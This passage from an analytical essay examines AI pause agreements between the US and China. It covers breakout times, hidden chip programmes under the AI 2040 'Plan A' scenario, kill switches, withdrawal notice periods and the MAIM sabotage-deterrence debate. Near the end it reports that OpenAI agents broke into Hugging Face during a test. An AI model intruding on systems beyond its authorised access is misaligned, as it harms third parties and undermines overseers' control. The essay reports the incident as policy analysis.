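Equal safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In the baseline, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader, and inspectors verified this, the simulated risk of catastrophe with a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. Both countries would then have more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months would be enough.

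Near-equal rivals are harder to hold to an agreement. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind relies on its own research, which doesn't fade as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible at the start, but not for long. If both countries have equally capable AI, the first secret advance puts the cheater ahead. Whether an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before it can use it. If six months is enough, no agreement holds at the baseline cost of monitoring.

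### What the model leaves open

Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and other reasonable inputs give very different dates. The chance of catastrophe in a race is 80% in the simulation, twice the 40% assumed in the payoffs. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after six months of safety research, and cooperation is then supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous than in the simulation, pausing is worth less, and at the baseline cost cooperation is supportable for only a few days. In all these cases, the window shrinks as compute grows.

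The model also assumes that a leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it, which is doubtful in the baseline case. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The calculation therefore applies where a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance if a state could exploit it before either side finished. If all that matters is who finishes first, this follower has little reason to cheat.

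The model counts only the resources that monitoring requires, which may be easy to provide in practice. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion, which is little compared with what companies spend on data centres. The model leaves out the risk that inspections will reveal things a state would rather hide from a rival. It also leaves out false alarms, which could lead a government to resume AI development and end a pause that nobody had violated.

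### A hidden programme under Plan A

The estimate for Plan A is much longer. In *AI 2040* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out the plan, the two governments agree in 2029 to slow AI development and make the research public. Both take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. They pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI is at about the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen.

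According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), inspectors would trace about 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records lead to many of the rest. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, then supposes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group behind the scenario calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

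The 1.5% is an allowance for what inspectors might miss. The hidden programme in one branch of the scenario is smaller, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of some 200 million worldwide, or 0.25%. The full 1.5% would be 3 million, six times as many.

Past smuggling offers a rough check on both figures. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute, so a hidden stock of half a million is plausible. But even 1.6 million is 0.8% of 200 million, so the 1.5% allowance looks reasonable unless smuggling grows as fast as the total number of chips.

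Plan A's decade is far longer than Gan's twelve months partly because its hidden programme has to gain a decisive advantage over a world that goes on developing AI openly until the mid-2030s. Gan's follower only has to pass a leader that has stopped.

The hidden programme also can't easily get more chips. Its initial share of compute may be similar to that of Gan's follower, since the follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. But the follower's compute doubles every six months, whereas under Plan A all new chips go to audited sites.

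Know-how matters at least as much. In Gan's model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models, but it tries to limit what a hidden programme can learn by restricting new algorithms and getting most of its progress from adding chips, which nobody can copy. A hidden programme that moved ahead of the published research would have to make further advances on its own.

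The simple formula shows roughly how much these differences matter. Without diffusion, the follower in the earlier example covers its six units at 0.2 a month, so it needs 30 months instead of 12. If it also has a sixteenth of the chips, its research runs at a quarter of the speed and it needs ten years. This calculation ignores the speed-up from better AI, but it shows that estimates of twelve months and ten years are compatible, because they answer different questions.

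The group says it remains substantially uncertain about the estimate of a decade, and its members had different intuitions about hidden programmes while they were writing. The estimate also assumes that the deal starts about a year before AI can automate coding, and the group considers hidden programmes much more worrying if it starts later. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. On that forecast, a deal in 2029 would start too late for the decade estimate to apply.

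A much more efficient way to train AI would be worse still. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that if researchers published one, modest hardware might be enough to build superintelligence. One reader wanted to restrict such research to people with security clearance. Another replied that the American and Chinese governments would both still have the method, and each could use it on chips hidden from the other. The group answered that Plan A already includes strong measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Those are fair points, but the estimate is still fragile. If methods kept improving threefold a year, after three years a hidden 0.25% of the world's chips could do what almost 7% could have done at the start.

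### Chips that a rival can disable

Plan A deliberately lets chips accumulate, so if the deal collapsed, both countries would race with far more compute than they had when they signed it. To make that growth reversible, Plan A proposes that each country let its rival disable its new data centres, either by giving the rival a kill switch or by building them in a third country within the rival's reach. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, both would lose the chips they had added and return to roughly their original compute. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

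In Gan's model, this would keep the catch-up time for an open breakout close to its original 12 months. It would also make the response faster, because a kill switch should work much more quickly than restarting a paused research programme. Each month the leader takes to restart brings the last supportable date forward by about four months. But a kill switch can't disable chips that nobody has found. If both countries disabled their declared data centres in response to a covert programme, the hidden chips would make up a larger share of those still working.

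Getting governments to accept such an arrangement may be harder than building it. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no way to settle disputes short of destruction. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project would go to experts who disagree. A government might also use the switch for unrelated reasons, for example because its economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's. Kokotajlo replied that the group would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation. That may be true once a deal exists, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know what could trigger the switch.

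The host countries would have their own demands. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Friedman adds that making each side vulnerable doesn't necessarily make the arrangement stable.

### Notice of withdrawal

When a state leaves openly, the notice period provides the warning. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period, based on how long it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's example, a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months,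 but the fastest completed took about four, so Finke uses the shorter time.

The recommendation assumes that members can neither prevent nor predict the outsider's build-up, and that construction doesn't get faster. A four-month notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. It is also much shorter than the 12 months in MIRI's draft, because it protects a member that has to respond to an outsider, while the longer period protects the remaining members by giving them more time to prepare for a state that leaves.

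Neither notice period should apply to a country responding to a proven breach. If the leader in Gan's model had to give four months' notice before restarting, it would need a catch-up time of almost 11 months, and the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to about month 4. With 12 months' notice, the agreement could never deter a secret advance.

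## Deterring a superintelligence project by threat of sabotage

In Gan's model, a leader that discovers cheating restarts its own research. It could instead sabotage the follower's project, and it could threaten to do so without having signed any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, argued that great powers will make such threats. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence. The argument has five steps:

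1. A state that alone has superintelligence endangers its rivals.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it.
4. They can do so before it succeeds.
5. States know all this, so they hold back.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend these steps against critics. Superintelligence might let its owner develop new weapons fast enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the owner lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, including the owner's allies. Rivals therefore have reason to act whether or not the owner keeps control. They also have the means to sabotage a project, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

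Hendrycks and Khoja never use the word "breakout", but the claim that rivals can act in time is a claim about breakout time. Their main red line, meaning an activity that would trigger sabotage, is an intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research. The September pause proposal treats that as the end of a breakout. Under MAIM, the clock starts there and runs until superintelligence, and the threat works only if

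time to detect + time to decide + time to sabotage < length of the recursion

### Prevention rather than retaliation

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. A country can retaliate after a nuclear strike lands, provided enough of its own weapons survive, so retaliation doesn't depend on breakout time, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by preemption, and say they drew the parallel with MAD for teaching purposes.

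This answers some of the objections. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made MAD stable and find all of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Two of them are that a country can retaliate after a first strike and that it knows who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because states sabotage a project for being dangerous, and the prospect of sabotage deters anyone who might pursue such a project. They are right about retaliation, but they also want early, mild sabotage to serve as a warning. A developer who doesn't know who is behind the sabotage, or mistakes it for a technical fault, learns little about what other states won't tolerate.

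The comparison with Iran also has a weakness, because Israel and the United States could bomb Iran in 2025 without fearing a nuclear response, whereas China and the United States would each be attacking a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Under MAIM, states would address this with an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from covert interference to open attack that lets a state show resolve gradually and gives its rival chances to back down. The ladder makes the lower steps credible but does less for the upper ones, which a state would need against a determined rival.

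### Whether a lead would be decisive

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would get far enough ahead to dominate. They note that China stayed only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. They also think China could very likely steal American model weights if it wanted to, and that nuclear forces could probably survive a first strike by a state with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a vast one. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the prospect of doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month".

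Suppose the leader starts a recursion six months before the follower does. At a decade of research per year, the leader completes five years' worth before the follower begins. At a decade per month, it completes sixty years' worth. Research might not sustain these speeds, since experiments need chips and time no matter how many AI researchers there are, but even five years' worth could give the leader a large military advantage.

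In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, expects a much slower transition. He thinks superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and that many of its advantages will take years to become tangible. On this view, no single moment would let one state impose its will on the others.

The speed of AI progress affects both a rival's motive for sabotage and the time it has to act. If progress is slow, the rival has time but little reason to act, because it can keep up. If progress is very fast, it has a strong reason to act but may not have time. MAIM therefore needs a breakout time that is neither too short nor too long, whereas for the negotiators with Iran a longer breakout time was always better. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney (2025)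 suggests that a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

### How long a recursion would last

David Abecassis does use the word "breakout" in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that presents his own views rather than the institute's. He worries about the very short "breakout" distance between an acceptable use of AI, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. He also worries that a recursion might end before anyone could identify it and respond. He gives no figure. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the worry as a recursion lasting days to weeks, and answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to respond.

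Neither side offers much evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja don't explain how the projections were made. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold cites a very fast case, the "fast takeoff" of minutes, hours or days in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom was describing a possibility, years before today's language models existed. Scher and colleagues expect months or a few years, much like Hendrycks and Khoja. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, expects a drawn-out process but doesn't say how long. All of these are judgements, because nobody has yet observed a recursion.

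Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, "months to years" includes cases in which MAIM would fail. If confirmation took the three months Heinonen estimated for a hidden breach in Iran, a three-month recursion would finish just as it was confirmed, while a two-year recursion would leave 21 months to respond. Detection might be faster in AI, because a spy inside a company could notice a recursion sooner than inspectors can analyse samples, or slower, because a recursion may look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre.

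### Where to draw the red line

If a recursion is too short to interrupt, states can draw the red line earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and say inspections and other transparency measures would help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. But earlier lines forbid activity that more closely resembles ordinary work.

In the earlier example, the five stages before autonomous research last 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. If the recursion itself then lasts one month, a rival that needs four months to detect, decide and act has to draw its line three months before autonomous research begins. A rival that needs a year has to draw it 11 months before autonomous research begins, during the second stage, when AI has only doubled the speed of research. A company with good programming tools might reach that point without intending a recursion.

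Abecassis gives several reasons why a line based on capabilities would be hard to monitor. AI tends to improve across the board, so a company that makes its model better at programming also makes it better at AI research. A foreign government would also have to judge from a distance what a new model can do, which is hard even for its developers. A state could advance in steps too small for any one to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Now that public models can handle day-long software tasks, much ordinary commercial work is already close to any line drawn around automated research.

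Abecassis would draw the line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are much easier to see. But both countries already have large AI data centres, so a threat to attack them would amount to a demand to dismantle an existing industry. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change as governments understand the stakes, since MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

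Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The example doesn't carry over well to superintelligence. A president could wait until the grid was down to decide whether the attack had crossed the line, but a government watching a possible recursion has to decide beforehand, so a vague line makes it easier to strike too early or too late.

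### Strikes on poor intelligence

Arnold describes how each mistake could happen. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might take this for a superintelligence project and sabotage it. Or American intelligence might miss an important new method. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US policymakers when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Arnold thinks the usual things to watch, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. Tracking researchers across a dozen or more companies is harder still, and governments may spread false information to make their programmes look less advanced.

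False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 200 AI projects, ten of which have crossed the red line. If they correctly flag 90% of those ten and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, they flag nine dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones, so about two thirds of their alarms are false. With an earlier red line, more harmless projects look suspicious. If the agencies wrongly flag 20% of the harmless projects, about four fifths of the alarms are false. A cautious government would wait for more evidence before attacking, but waiting uses up the breakout time.

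Arnold also fears that each side might attack first because it expects the other to do so. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that states with poor information would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, which would at least give them agreed steps of escalation, inspections and a habit of talking about red lines.

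That is a good answer if governments are already likely to consider sabotage. Mazarr saw little sign that they were in early 2026. US officials thought their country was ahead and would stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. If so, announcing a doctrine of sabotage might create the fear it is supposed to manage. But attitudes could change quickly if a recursion looked close, and governments would find it hard to agree on rules during a crisis.

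*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to enforce a line if it needs inspections to detect when a rival crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and move to inspections later, which seems workable as long as AI companies remain easy to spy on. But Arnold points out that a spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal the secrets behind it, and so speed up their own country's project.

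### How much time sabotage would buy

The RAND critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose no more if its programme were sabotaged than if it halted the programme itself, so it may as well try. This overlooks that a state could give up only the recursion and keep its data centres for everything else, which it couldn't do if a rival had destroyed them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and might choose less alarming methods.

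Abecassis makes a stronger objection, which is that sabotage only delays a project. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

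A simple calculation gives an idea of the delay when the weights and the researchers survive. If research continues at a fraction s of its former speed until the developer has replaced the lost chips, then

Delay = replacement time × (1 − s)

On Gan's assumptions, losing three quarters of the chips would halve the speed of research. For the replacement time, Finke's construction figures give a rough range of four to 12 months. For a project with a year to go, the delays are:

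| Chips lost | Delay if replacement takes 4 months | Delay if replacement takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 2 months | 6 months |
| All | 4 months | 12 months |

Spare chips elsewhere would shorten these delays. Repeated sabotage or a shortage of new chips would lengthen them. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The scenario in the bottom row is unlikely. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

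A delay of a few months can still matter. If the follower is six months behind, delaying the leader by six months wipes out the lead. That wouldn't prevent superintelligence, but it might prevent one state from having it alone, which is the danger MAIM is mainly meant to address. The leader would probably retaliate against a follower that kept racing during the delay. It might also move its research to protected or hidden sites, making the next breach harder to detect, much as the bombing of Iran ended the inspections there.

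Delaney has tried to estimate the odds, relying on one analyst's judgement and taking the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by Delaney's definitions, the delay requires only the first two conditions, so its chance is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

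### Signals between Washington and Beijing

Instead of threatening sabotage, Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Mazarr argues that this is closer to the real logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). Under MAIM, by contrast, states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Protection makes a mistaken attack less tempting, but it also shields a real recursion from sabotage. It is the better choice if Mazarr is right that progress will be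 gradual, but dangerous if a recursion can produce sudden dominance.

Either approach requires the two governments to talk, and they began to in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Chen of Reuters reported on 4 September that the first talks were due in mid-September and that the United States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. Later that month, after a summit, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

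An incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for sabotage. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have taken it for the first step of an attack. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites the incident as a reason sustained communication has become more important. With a channel, Washington could quickly explain what happened, but this would help only if Beijing believed the explanation. The channel would do little to reveal a recursion that a government wanted to hide.

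It also leaves the red lines unsettled. According to the Tsinghua commentary, China had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical best practices and avoid anything like an arms control deal. Modest talks may be easier to keep going. But MAIM depends on each government knowing which AI projects the other would sabotage, and they wouldn't learn that from an exchange of best practices.
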